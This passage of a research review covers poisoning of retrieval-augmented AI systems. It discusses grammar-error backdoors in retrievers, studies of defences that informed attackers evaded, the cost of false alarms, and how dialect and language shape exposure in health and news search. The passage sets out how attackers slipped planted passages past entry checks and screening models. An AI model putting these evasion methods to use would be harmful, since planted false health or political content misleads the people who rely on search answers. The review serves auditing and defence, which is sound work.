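The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models. It failed on all eight models trained by an attacker who knew the method and targeted it directly, and the backdoors in those models still worked every time. Khilar tested models that generate text, not retrievers. The method looks for individual tokens, so it might work better on a trigger like "author" than on grammar errors, which Long and colleagues drew from about 1,000 substitutions.

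Other detectors have similar limits. Khilar reports that the best method that runs the suspect model found 36 of 41 backdoored language models without a false alarm. Classifiers that use only the weights were perfect on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but their AUC fell to 0.65 at 7 billion. They also need hundreds of labelled clean and poisoned models, and nobody has published such a set for retrievers.

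### Defences tested against attackers who know about them

Combining several checks should make an attack harder, and four recent studies tested complete defences. Zhang, Xin and colleagues ran their 13 attacks against seven published defences. Mohanty and colleagues built a three-part filter called TriShieldRAG, and Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) built another in *TRIS*. Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, used a small model to screen each retrieved passage.

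Success in the table means the language model's answer did what the attacker wanted. Each cell gives the success rate without the defence, then with it. The first three rows are for Natural Questions.

| Study | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker who knew about it | When the planted text appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xin and colleagues (TrustRAG, the strongest of the seven overall) | 62%, then 5% | Not tested | For one known question or, in three other attacks, for any question with a chosen phrase |
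| Munir and colleagues | 67%, then 3% | 45%, then 15% | For one known question |
| Mohanty and colleagues | 79%, then 1% | 56%, then 62% | For one known question |
| Ghadamyari and Habibi | 13.6%, then 5.7% | 6.5%, then 3.5% | For the question that the altered page already answered |

Only the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested a phrase that could occur in many different questions. None of the four studies tested grammar errors as a trigger. The evidence on defences against that trigger comes from the tests by Long and colleagues.

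#### Why TriShieldRAG did worse than no defence

TriShieldRAG screens documents as they enter the corpus, re-ranks the retrieved ones by trust, and has three language models from different companies vote on the answer. Mohanty and colleagues tested it on 100 questions, planting five passages for each in the full Natural Questions corpus of 2.7 million passages. When the attacker didn't know about the defense, the entry check provided nearly all the protection, blocking planted text on 99 of the 100 questions. An attacker who knew how the check worked got all 500 planted passages past it without access to the retriever.

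The other two parts then made matters worse. The trust score is higher for passages that agree with one another, as planted passages making the same false claim do. Once planted passages made up about 21% of the retrieved set on Natural Questions, they began to score higher than genuine ones. On two other collections, the thresholds were 25% and 56%. When the three language models disagreed, the system dropped the passage with the lowest trust score and tried again, and that passage was now often a genuine one.

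The vote could not correct this because all three models had read the same passages. When all five passages were planted, agreement between the models averaged 0.96 out of 1, and the answer was wrong 99% of the time. With no planted passages, the system still discarded a genuine one on 11 of 100 questions. On HotpotQA, the defence made almost no difference against the informed attacker (85% with it, 86% without). The harm may therefore be specific to Natural Questions, but the defence failed to protect against this attacker on both datasets.

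#### What TRIS gains from its checks

TRIS filters the top 50 passages with two checks that take little compute and an optional third that takes more. It embeds the passages again with a second model and keeps the largest cluster, then drops any passage whose opening closely repeats the question. The third check uses a language model to test whether each passage contradicts the model's existing knowledge. Against the unaware attacker, the repetition check alone cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 4%.

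The informed attacker evaded the repetition check. Clustering still reduced success from 45% to 32%, and the slow check reduced it further to 15%, adding 16 to 19 seconds per query. When Munir and colleagues replaced the second embedding model with the retriever's own, the success rate was 33% instead of 32%, so the independent model, which was central to their design, produced no measurable gain. They did not test attackers who also knew which embedding model and thresholds TRIS used.

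The compute-heavy check depends on the language model already knowing the answer. On ten questions about events after its training data ended, the model made no judgement. This is safer than guessing, but it means the check offers no protection for questions about recent news.

#### Screening passages one at a time

Ghadamyari and Habibi asked a small model whether each passage gave instructions to an AI and whether it was filler or misleading. In their first test, attackers hid instructions in forum pages. The table's baseline attack success rate of 13.6% includes standard cleaning of the pages, and the rate without cleaning was 27.9%. When another language model could see the screening scores and rewrite the instructions up to eight times, every page evaded screening at the stricter threshold. The attack still became weaker, because instructions that no longer addressed the AI directly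 often failed to influence it. False factual claims may not lose strength in this way, since they do not need to instruct the AI.

In the second test, two thirds of the candidate pages were fake. Screening only the top ten results left an average of 0.8 pages per query, and accuracy was 23%, compared with 28% without screening. Screening all 30 candidates before choosing the top ten raised accuracy to 83%, one percentage point below the accuracy on a clean pool. When planted passages crowd out the evidence, screening needs to happen early enough for genuine pages to replace them.

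The screening model also judged whether each passage was relevant to the query, but Ghadamyari and Habibi left using that score to later work. It could be the most useful score against the grammar-error backdoor, whose planted passages are mostly off topic, but nobody has tested this.

#### The cost when nobody is attacking

Some defences reduce accuracy even when no planted passages are retrieved. When the Phantom attack was tested on Natural Questions, the retriever never returned the planted passages, so the system was effectively answering clean questions. Its accuracy was 99% without a defence, 98% with InstructRAG, which works through the instructions given to the language model, and 82% with TrustRAG, the defence that stopped the most attacks.

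Adding more passages that contain the right answers can also protect a system. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues did this without any other defence, the success rate of the basic PoisonedRAG attack fell from 62% to 11% with a medium expansion of the corpus and to 3% with a large one. The operator must know which subjects need more coverage, but doesn't have to identify any planted text.

### Why most flagged passages are innocent

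Suppose a filter catches 90% of planted passages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. That would be a strong result in most of these studies. The corpus in the main grammar-error experiment held 21,015,324 passages, 10,000 of them planted, so the filter would flag

$$0.9 \times 10{,}000 + 0.01 \times 21{,}005{,}324 \approx 9{,}000 + 210{,}000 = 219{,}000$$

Only about 4% of the flagged passages are planted. The filter wrongly flags just 1% of clean passages, but there are 2,100 clean passages for every planted one, so it flags about 21 clean passages for each planted passage in the corpus.

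At 30 seconds per passage, one person would need about 1,825 hours to read everything flagged, which is nearly a year of full-time work. Only one in every 24 of these passages would be planted, so the reviewer might easily start to miss them. Many would also be hard to recognise, because genuine passages contain grammar errors too. If reviewers mistook 2% of the genuine passages for planted ones, they would delete about 4,200 genuine passages. They would never see the 1,000 planted passages that the filter missed.

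Deleting everything flagged would avoid the review but remove 210,000 sound passages. The losses would probably not be random, because a filter that looks for unusual language would remove more text by people who write in a dialect or a second language. This could leave gaps for planted passages to fill.

For half of the flagged passages to be planted, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 2,300 clean ones (0.043%). Small tests can't establish a rate that low. Ghadamyari and Habibi tested their filter on 186 deliberately difficult harmless passages, and it wrongly flagged four. Even if it had flagged none, the true false-alarm rate on such passages could plausibly have been as high as 1.6%.

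The result improves greatly if the auditor applies the filter where planted material is more common. The table uses the same filter throughout. Its figures for search results are based on the assumption that each affected query returned just one planted passage.

| What the filter screens | Planted or altered share | Share of flagged items that are planted or altered |
|---|---|---|
| The whole corpus | 0.048% | 4% |
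| Top five results for clean queries | 0.11% | 9% |
| Top five results for queries with errors | 3.8% | 78% |
| The retriever's training pairs | 20% | 96% |

An auditor who has used paired queries to find a suspicious feature should have people read the results for queries with that feature before they read the corpus. The retriever's training data is a better place to start if the operator still has it, because this attack requires altering so much of that data. The percentages assume that the filter works equally well everywhere, but a real filter may not.

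Screening a whole corpus by machine is affordable, but dealing with the flagged passages costs more. At the speed and price Ghadamyari and Habibi report, their model could screen 21 million passages in about 18 days on one graphics card, for roughly $320.

A second filter could reduce the number of flagged passages. If two filters each caught 90% of planted passages and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag about 10,200 passages, 79% of them planted. But their mistakes may well overlap. For example, two filters that look for unusual language will tend to flag the same clean passages and miss the same fluent planted ones. An auditor can check for overlap before relying on the pair by running both filters on a sample of known clean passages and counting how many both flag. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag about one clean passage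 in 10,000, so the sample needs tens of thousands of passages.

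## Health search: who is exposed, by dialect, spelling and language

Paired queries measure how often a planted passage appears once somebody types the trigger. The number of people it reaches also depends on how often people type that trigger. If the trigger is a grammar mistake or an unusual spelling, the passage can reach one community several times as often as another. Researchers have measured how health results vary with dialect, wording and language, but almost none of their tests involved planted passages.

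### Estimating reach

Reach is the number of searches that show somebody a planted passage. Suppose people make $N$ searches and a share $g$ of them contain the trigger. If the attack success rate is $s_1$ for those searches and $s_0$ for the rest, then

$$\text{reach}=N\,[\,g\,s_1+(1-g)\,s_0\,]$$

The table describes a hypothetical health site that handles 100,000 searches and unknowingly runs a retriever with the grammar-error backdoor. It uses the rates that Long and colleagues measured on Natural Questions, 18.92% for queries with grammar errors and 0.53% for queries without.

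| Share of searches with errors | Planted passage shown, searches with errors | Planted passage shown, other searches | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 530 | 530 |
| 5% | 946 | 504 | about 1,450 |
| 30% | 5,676 | 371 | about 6,050 |

The 5% and 30% are assumed, and the rates come from English trivia questions, so the totals are illustrations rather than forecasts. At the 30% share, the rates for the other four question sets in the same experiment give a reach of about 2,900 to 16,700.

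Comparing groups is more useful than looking at totals. Suppose one group makes errors in 5% of its searches, and another, which accounts for a tenth of the site's traffic, makes errors in 30%. Reach for the whole site is then about 1,900, and the second group gets nearly a third of it, which an operator would not see from the site-wide figure alone.

Errors also tend to come from the same people. Liang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PersonalQuery-Benchmark*, found in Amazon customers' past reviews that individuals have lasting typing habits, such as swapping letters or hitting neighbouring keys. They used those habits to write 6,516 product queries, and the rankings changed even though the customer was looking for the same product.

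Habits like these change what a 5% share means. If everyone makes errors in 5% of searches, a person who searches ten times has about a 14% chance of seeing a planted passage. If instead one person in 20 makes an error in every search, that person's chance over ten searches is about 88% and everyone else's is about 5%. Reach is the same in both cases, so auditors should also report the number of different people affected, if the operator's logs allow it.

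Verb errors trigger Long and colleagues' backdoor far more often than preposition errors do, so two groups with equal shares of faulty queries can differ widely in exposure. An auditor with data on error types should apply the formula to each type separately.

### Why the share differs between groups

In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) attribute mistakes in queries to hurried typing, slips of the finger and a limited command of grammar. Anyone can type in a hurry, but a limited command of grammar mostly affects people writing in a second language. Exposure also depends on which errors the attacker chooses, because a backdoor trained on one group's mistakes will probably respond best to queries from people who make the same ones.

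Many other searchers use spellings that differ from the standard but aren't mistakes. People often leave out accents when they type, and sometimes the fuller spelling causes trouble. Everyday Arabic omits most vowel marks, while poetry often keeps them. In *What the Query Remembers* (2026), a test of search over classical Arabic poetry, removing the marks raised the share of queries with the right poem in the top five by 27 to 47 percentage points for three dense retrievers. Merging variant forms of certain letters, a standard step when matching Arabic words, lowered it by 1.9 to 8.9 points. Standardizing spelling can therefore help or hurt search, depending on which differences it removes.

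People who mix an Indian language with English often type both in Roman letters, which adds spelling variants because the Indian words have no standard Roman spelling. Annotators for *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) said that this is the dominant way to write mixed Hindi and English informally. A retriever trained on Hindi in its own script may treat health questions typed this way as noise.

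The dialects of the Saarland, in western Germany, have no official spelling rules, according to *Saar-Voice* (2026), which describes a collection of recordings from the region. It cites a survey in which 65% of participating speakers of German dialects opposed introducing a standard. A search operator could therefore "correct" queries in these dialects only by converting them to another variety of German, which many speakers would not welcome.

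A system can also treat a local norm as an error. "Diarrhoea" is correct in Britain, but a model trained mostly on American text is less likely to predict it than "diarrhea". *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. American spellings made up 73% to 87% of the spelling pairs in six large collections of text for training language models. Across ten models, the British form was harder to predict than the American one when both had the same number of tokens.

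Nayeem and Rafiei did not test retrievers, so their result doesn't show that British spellings lead to worse search results. But a filter that discards unpredictable text would probably rate a British page as slightly less predictable than the same page in American spelling. A 2023 study by Chari, MacAvaney and Ounis, the one relevant comparison of retrievers, is mildly reassuring. It found that neural retrievers were biased toward American spellings but still performed well on British ones.

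### Health questions in African American Language

The most direct evidence on dialect comes from *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, September 2026). It compared health questions in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, with questions in White Mainstream English, the variety American institutions usually treat as standard. The corpus held 112,165 replies by doctors to patients on an advice website, and the right answer to each question was the doctor's original reply.

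Tang and colleagues ran two tests. In the controlled test, they used software to rewrite 4,999 White Mainstream English questions three times each with features of African American Language, intending to keep the medical content the same. In the natural test, they used a classifier to find 647 questions that patients had written in African American Language and compared them with 659 that other patients had written in White Mainstream English.

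Each search's score is its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer comes first, 0.5 if second, 0.33 if third, and so on. If the right answer dropped from first to second place for one question in ten, the gap in average score would be 0.05.

| Retriever | Gap, rewritten questions | Gap, natural questions | Gain from translating the natural questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
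| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.023 |

All six retrievers ranked the right answer lower, on average, for questions in African American Language. Eleven of the 12 gaps were statistically significant. The exception was BGE-large on natural questions (p = 0.10).

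It is less certain how much of this comes from dialect. The rewriting software made mistakes that no speaker would make, such as "Shems" for "I'm" and "for me" in place of "my", and it sometimes changed "I" to "she" halfway through a question. Tang and colleagues accept that this probably inflated the gaps in the controlled test. The natural questions avoid this problem, but they come from different patients with different complaints. Words such as "periods" and "baby" were more common in the African American Language group, so its questions may have been harder to match because of their topics.

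The last column of the table helps separate these explanations. Tang and colleagues had a language model translate each natural question from African American Language into White Mainstream English, then searched again for the same answer. BGE-large, Llama-Nemotron and BM25 did better, which suggests that dialect was part of their problem. The other three hardly changed, although they had some of the larger gaps on natural questions. Either the translations lost medical details, or most of the gap for these three came from the questions' content. Tang and colleagues estimate from this result that the dialect penalty for the strong retrievers is no more than about 0.015 on natural questions.

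The evidence for a dialect penalty is therefore good for three of the six retrievers and weaker for the other three, where it comes mainly from questions rewritten by software. Overall, the gap was about 1.7 times as large on natural questions as on rewritten ones. Patients who wrote in African American Language got worse results, whatever the cause.

Paraphrasing removed the grammar-error trigger in Long and colleagues' test, but a system that rewrites queries as a defence may serve speakers of African American Language less well. Tang and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models struggle to interpret and rewrite this variety. In their own test, translating queries closed the gap only for BGE-large.

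They also trained a simple classifier on the query embeddings of the four openly available dense retrievers to tell the rewritten questions from the originals, and it reached an F1 score of about 99%. Embeddings that separate the two this clearly meet the basic condition for a dialect to act as a trigger. The classifier may have detected the software's mistakes as well as the dialect, though, and a recognisable difference doesn't have to affect the ranking.

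Dialect can also reduce performance after retrieval, so an auditor who measures only retrieval could miss part of the harm. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested AI agents that handle email and found that requests in several dialects of English lowered performance on all three of its benchmarks, even when the agent had retrieved the right evidence. The test was a deliberate worst case, because the rewritten requests used dialect features as densely as linguists have ever recorded.

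### Misspellings, mixed languages and unstandardised dialects

Spelling mistakes lower the quality of answers even without an attack. Jang and colleagues tested systems in which the language model decides whether and when to search. Adding spelling errors reduced the accuracy of the larger of their two models from 63.4% to 50.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. That test used BM25, which performs worse when a misspelled word no longer matches anything. They then repeated the test with Contriever, a dense retriever.

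| Language model and way of deciding when to search | Original questions | Questions reworded by people | Questions with spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, searches when unsure | 37.6% | 17.9% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plans its own searches | 20.2% | 12.1% | 9.8% |
| QwQ-32B, searches when unsure | 26.6% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| QwQ-32B, plans its own searches | 59.2% | 43.4% | 45.8% |

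In three of the four rows, ordinary rewording by people caused larger drops than the spelling errors, even though the errors were worse than most people's typing. Software turned one question into "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri". The questions were general knowledge in English, so the drops may differ in size for health questions, but the direction is probably the same.

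Spelling errors do not always raise exposure in a system like this. When questions were misspelled, the models more often skipped a needed search, in up to 9.4% of cases. A system that doesn't search can't show a planted passage, although it may well give a wrong answer from memory. An auditor should therefore record whether a search took place and count a query as exposed only if it did.

Mixing languages within a query has a similar effect. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical literature in *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*. They rewrote 50 English queries about COVID-19 as a mixture of English and Chinese and left the 171,332 English documents unchanged. The scores below are out of 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

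| Method | English queries | Mixed queries |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 55.6 | 46.4 |
| e5-large-v2, trained mainly on English | 66.6 | 50.4 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 71.6 | 56.5 |
| bge-m3, multilingual | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, multilingual | 94.7 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a cross-encoder | 84.6 | 69.9 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that multilingual training helps but doesn't solve the problem. It helped unevenly on these medical queries, where the multilingual version of e5 lost 15 points and the English version lost 16. The re-ranker lost about as much, so a second stage can't be relied on to correct the first stage's results. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 queries, all written by three of the researchers.

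Their embedding plots look much like what Tang and colleagues found for dialect. For e5-large-v2, the English queries and their mixed-language versions formed two separate clusters, even though each pair had the same meaning. It is unclear how common mixed-language queries are in health search. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of Bing's logs in which such queries made up around 27% of entertainment traffic.

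For dialects without a standard spelling, the main evidence comes from documents written in dialect. In *Cross-Dialect Information Retrieval*, Litschko, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used standard German queries to search Wikipedia articles in seven regional languages and dialects of Germany. Bavarian articles spell München (Munich) as Minga, Münch'n, Minkn and several other ways, and the researchers found an average of 2.5 accepted variants for each name or term they checked. When they also counted documents with a variant spelling as relevant, all three retrieval methods scored lower, with BM25 falling from 0.390 to 0.353 and the best dense method from 0.428 to 0.411.

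Translating the documents into standard German raised scores by 0.15 to 0.29, far more than the spelling variants had lowered them. But the translation model was probably trained on Wikipedia, including sentences that give the standard name next to the dialect one. The study did not test the reverse case, in which a patient types a question in dialect and searches standard German pages. It shows that one spelling per dialect is too few for an audit, because a retriever can handle Minga and fail on Minkn.

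### How wording changes health results

Health results also depend on how people frame a question. In May 2026, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran 84 breast cancer queries on TikTok search from 30 new US accounts (*How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, 2026). Some queries used clinical terms, some sought other patients' stories and some leaned towards alternative medicine. The table shows the share of cancer-related videos that contained possible misinformation.

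| Kind of query | Noticing symptoms | During treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical, such as "core needle biopsy breast" | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Other patients' experience, such as "breast cancer not alone" | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Alternative medicine, such as "breast swelling herbal remedies" | 54.1% | 53.5% |

Searches for patients' stories also use everyday language, so everyday wording does not explain the difference. Part of the difference arises because people who search for herbal remedies get videos about herbal remedies. The researchers therefore included in the alternative-medicine group queries that express distrust without naming a remedy, such as "avoid biopsy breast lump". They report one rate for the whole group, so it is unclear how much those queries contribute.

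The labels are also rough. A small language model judged each video from one screenshot and the visible text, and the researchers call the result "possible" misinformation. Each of the six combinations in the table had only 14 queries. The gap is so large that mislabelling is unlikely to account for all of it, but it doesn't show whether anyone planted the videos, since people who sell or believe in alternative treatments make such videos openly.

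These percentages can't go straight into the reach formula, because they are shares of videos, while the attack success rate is a share of searches. The clinical queries about symptoms returned about 20 cancer-related videos each. If 6.3% of the videos contained misinformation and those videos were scattered at random, about 73% of the searches would show at least one. The true figure is probably lower, since such videos are likely to cluster on certain queries. An auditor who compares a rate per result with a rate per search could badly misjudge which system is safer.

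AI search tools showed the same sensitivity to framing in early 2025. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, searched for 13 diagnoses that doctors dispute. Google's AI Overviews always mentioned the dispute when the query was just the condition's name, but did so for only 56% of queries that asked for its symptoms. Asking why a procedure is safe also returned mostly different pages from asking why it is dangerous, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.16 for Google. The tools have changed since, so an auditor should treat these figures as a reason to test framing, not as current error rates.

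### How language changes health results

The language of a health question strongly affects whose pages an AI answer cites. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, collected 1,920 Google and Baidu responses to health queries in 12 countries and four languages. In four countries, they asked Google the same questions in English and in a local language and measured the share of cited sites with the country's own web suffix.

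| Country | Local sites cited, English query | Local sites cited, local-language query |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% |
| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% |

For English queries from India and Nigeria, the local shares were 2.3% and 0.2%. Counting by web suffix undercounts local sources, because an Indian hospital with a ".com" address doesn't count as Indian. The undercount affects comparisons between countries more than comparisons between languages within one country, where the increase ranged from 3.5-fold to 13.5-fold.

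Zha and Chang measured which sources were cited and did not check whether the advice was correct. Their results still matter to an auditor because a planted page competes with different pages in each language, and an English audit run from Seoul would cover few of the Korean ones. Google's overviews in the United States cited YouTube, which Google owns and where anyone can post, more than any other site, and several of Baidu's top sources belong to Baidu.

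Evidence is mixed on whether English speakers get better online health information than speakers of other languages. For questions about cannabidiol (CBD) and obesity, *In Web We Trust* found that Italian queries on Google mostly led to shops promoting the product, while English ones more often led to neutral health portals. *Assessing the quality of online resources for vascular neurosurgery* found that English websites on brain and skull-base surgery scored slightly higher than German ones, with median scores of 43 and 41, a difference the study described as small. *Quality of English‐ and Spanish‐language online content about prostate cancer genetics* found no significant difference in quality, and the Spanish material was easier to understand and act on. An auditor therefore has to check whether each topic is well covered or close to a data void in each language.

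Language models also judge health claims less reliably in some languages, which affects any defence that asks a model to screen passages. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, gave seven language models 1,975 nutrition and health claims that British or EU regulators had authorised, translated into 21 languages. The models accepted about 97% of the claims in English, 98% in Portuguese, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. None of the models searched for evidence.

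Every claim in that test was true, so a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The test measured how often models reject true claims, but not how often they accept false ones. If a model used to screen passages made errors at the same rates, it would remove about 30 of every 1,000 true claims in English and about 110 in Persian. A filter tuned on English could therefore remove some reliable Persian material and leave planted passages with less competition.

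Even the English figure makes the models look more accurate than they are. On 9,088 true and false English claims from news and science that journalists had checked, the same models were wrong between 28% and 44% of the time. That range is much larger than the gap between English and Persian. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and machine translation may account for some of the differences between languages.

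### From uneven retrieval to uneven exposure

These studies show that the right health answer ranks lower for some ways of writing, and that different sources appear for different framings and languages. People who write in those ways may also see more planted passages, but this is an inference, and it depends on how the planted passage's score changes along with the right answer's.

The toy embedding from the first section illustrates the condition if its second number stands for dialect instead of grammar. A standard query is at (1, 0), and a dialect version of it might be at (0.8, 0.8), a little weaker on topic. With the dialect query, the score of the sound passage at (0.9, 0) drops from 0.9 to 0.72. A planted passage on the same topic in standard English, at (0.8, 0), drops from 0.8 to 0.64 and still ranks below the sound one, so the dialect speaker gets a weaker match but no extra exposure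 to that planted passage. A planted passage full of dialect features, at (0.1, 0.9), rises from 0.1 to 0.80 and ranks first.

Uneven retrieval therefore leads to uneven exposure when the planted text shares the searcher's way of writing, or when something else keeps the planted text's score up while the sound passage's score falls. Tang and colleagues recorded only how far the right answer dropped, not which documents replaced it or whether those were harmful. None of the corpora used by Tang, Jang, Zeng or Litschko and their colleagues contained planted passages. The only direct evidence that a way of writing can bring up planted text is the grammar-error experiment, which used English trivia.

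A limited search of research papers found no test of a planted health passage in a language other than English, though one may exist, since the search did not cover news reports or Chinese-language publications. The closest results cover only part of the question. Chen and colleagues repeated their contest between attackers on mMARCO, a multilingual version of MS MARCO, and found that changing the language made no real difference, but those attacks targeted non-health questions that the attackers already knew. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes planting content in a medical knowledge base of images and text, but does not compare groups of searchers.

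An auditor with a private copy of a health corpus could run the missing test without showing anyone false advice. The auditor would add harmless passages with a recognisable marker, some in the standard language and some in the dialect or spelling under test, and send matched questions in both forms. The attack success rates for the two forms would give $s_1$ and $s_0$ for that population. The auditor could estimate $g$ from a sample of the operator's logs, if the people labelling it know the dialect well enough to tell it from a typing mistake.

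## News search: how the language of the question changes the sources

Governments have published false news stories in many languages, and researchers have tested search engines and chatbots by asking about them. A question in Russian often brings up very different sources from the same question in English. The reason is disputed. Someone may have planted those sources to be retrieved, or they may rank high because little else exists in that language.

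### One false story in four languages

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, pro-Kremlin media claimed that the United States was funding laboratories there to develop biological weapons. That June, Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues (2024, *Algorithmically Curated Lies*) tested how search engines handled the story by entering the query "ukraine biolabs" in English, German, Ukrainian and Russian on Google, Bing and Yandex, Russia's largest search engine. Automated browsers ran the searches from Paris, Frankfurt and Zurich and cleared their history each time.

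Coders then labelled the pages in the top ten as debunking the story, promoting it, or only mentioning it. Pages in the last group repeated the claim without making clear whether the source believed it. The table shows Google's results.

| Language of the query | Results debunking the story | Results promoting it |
|---|---|---|
| English | 76.9% | 19.9% |
| German | 84.3% | 10.0% |
| Ukrainian | 77.8% | 22.2% |
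| Russian | 26.7% | 63.8% |

Kuznetsova and colleagues summarise the effect of language with odds ratios, where the odds are the number of pages that promote the story divided by the number that debunk it. For English on Google, the odds are 19.9 ÷ 76.9 = 0.26, or about one promoting page for every four debunking ones. For Russian, they are 63.8 ÷ 26.7 = 2.39. Dividing 2.39 by 0.26 gives an odds ratio of 9.2, which is easy to misread as meaning that Russian results are nine times as likely to promote the story. They are 3.2 times as likely, at 63.8% compared with 19.9% for English.

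The audit's best-known figures compare pages that only mention the story with pages that debunk it, across all three engines. The odds of a mention rather than a debunking were 29 times as high in Russian as in English, 21 times as high in German and four times as high in Ukrainian. The effect on users also depends on how common mentions were in English, which these ratios don't show. The table shows what the Russian ratio, 29.45, would mean for four possible English shares, counting only pages that either mention or debunk the story.

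| Mentions in English | Odds in English | Odds in Russian | Mentions in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.55 | 61% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 7.36 | 88% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 29.45 | 97% |

The same ratio can therefore describe a 23-fold increase or one that is less than twofold.

It also describes the milder kind of exposure. For pages that promoted the story, the odds in Russian were only three times those in English, and German did not differ significantly from English. The threefold figure averages over engines with opposite results. Google returned far more promoting pages for Russian queries than for English ones, while Yandex returned fewer (57.2% against 71.1%).

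Most of this pattern can arise without anyone planting passages. The engines favoured news outlets in nearly every case. In English and German, this tended to bring up debunkings, but many of the largest Russian-language outlets belong to the state. Russian state-sponsored sites supplied 42.9% of Google's results for the Russian query and 1.5% for the Ukrainian one. Google also often returned petitions from the Ukrainian president's official website that called the laboratories "factories of death", and these look more like planting. Anyone who passes the site's loose identity checks can post a petition, and Kuznetsova and colleagues suspect that trolls posted these.

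The audit covers a single query over two days, and its 15,957 results came from only 381 different pages, so it provides little evidence about other questions. Rankings could also change fast, as on Yandex, where the share of Ukrainian results promoting the story fell from about 55% to between 0% and 12.5% within two days.

A later dataset, described in *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), covers more stories. It has a neutral and a loaded query for each of 20 pro-Kremlin narratives, which native speakers translated into nine languages. The team ran the queries on four search engines in January 2024, and trained coders judged whether each of 2,183 sampled pages supported the narrative. The share of pages that did was 36% for Russian, 21% for German, 20% for English, 15% for Ukrainian and 8% for Hindi. The odds ratio between Russian and English is 2.25, far below 29, partly because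 pages that only mentioned a narrative did not count as support. The coders agreed only moderately, so small differences between languages mean little.

Tonneau and colleagues also checked the pages against a list of known propaganda sites. The list missed most of the pages that supported a narrative, because mainstream sites carried such material too. An audit that counts listed sources can therefore reach a different result from one that reads the pages.

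### Election questions put to AI assistants

NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga counted sources on a much larger scale. Its study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), covered 18,263 answers about the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* gives a total of 31,739 when answers about the Swedish election are included. The table shows how many answers cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced.

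| Language of the question | Latvian election | Swedish election |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 20.9% |
| English | 9.8% | 0.6% or less |
| Latvian | 4.0% | – |
| Swedish, Arabic or Somali | – | 0.6% or less |

*При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* (bb.lv, 2026) reports that the Centre's director, Jānis Sārts, had said earlier, in September 2026, that somebody had most likely poisoned language models deliberately ahead of the Latvian vote. Sārts cited a test of more than 50 questions and a comparison with another country, where the Centre had not found the same pattern.

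In the November report, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues instead attribute the gap mainly to how AI assistants retrieve sources in Russian, for three reasons.

- Of 4,531 citations of hostile-state sources, 44 came from the Pravda network, a group of websites that critics accuse of feeding propaganda to AI systems. The assistants cited the Russian foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and long-established Russian-language sites far more often.
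- Russian-language answers about Sweden showed a similar pattern, which a campaign aimed at Latvia would not explain.
- The rate did not rise as the Latvian election approached. This is the weakest of the three, because material planted years earlier would also produce a steady rate.

Latvia's rate was still about 14 percentage points higher than Sweden's. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the difference to Latvia's Russian-language media, which Russia has long tried to influence.

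None of these figures is an attack success rate. The answers were generally factual, and an answer about Moscow's position may reasonably cite the Russian foreign ministry. But only 42 of the 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media named the outlet in the text.

The sources also depended on the assistant. For Russian questions about Latvia, the share of answers citing hostile-state sources was 57.5% for Gemini, 41.4% for Claude, 20% for Google AI Overviews and 16.8% for OpenAI Search. The wording of the question mattered too. A hostile-state source appeared in 80% of answers to a question about discrimination against Russian speakers, compared with 56.7% for a neutral question about minority-language rights.

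Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, found a similar effect of wording without using Russian. Four chatbots answered 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, and 18% of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for questions that demanded support for a fixed opinion. Language made little difference: 12 of 60 answers cited such sources in both Spanish and Italian, and 9 of 60 did in both French and German. Together with the Swedish figures, this suggests that the large gap in citations is specific to Russian and not common to all languages other than English.

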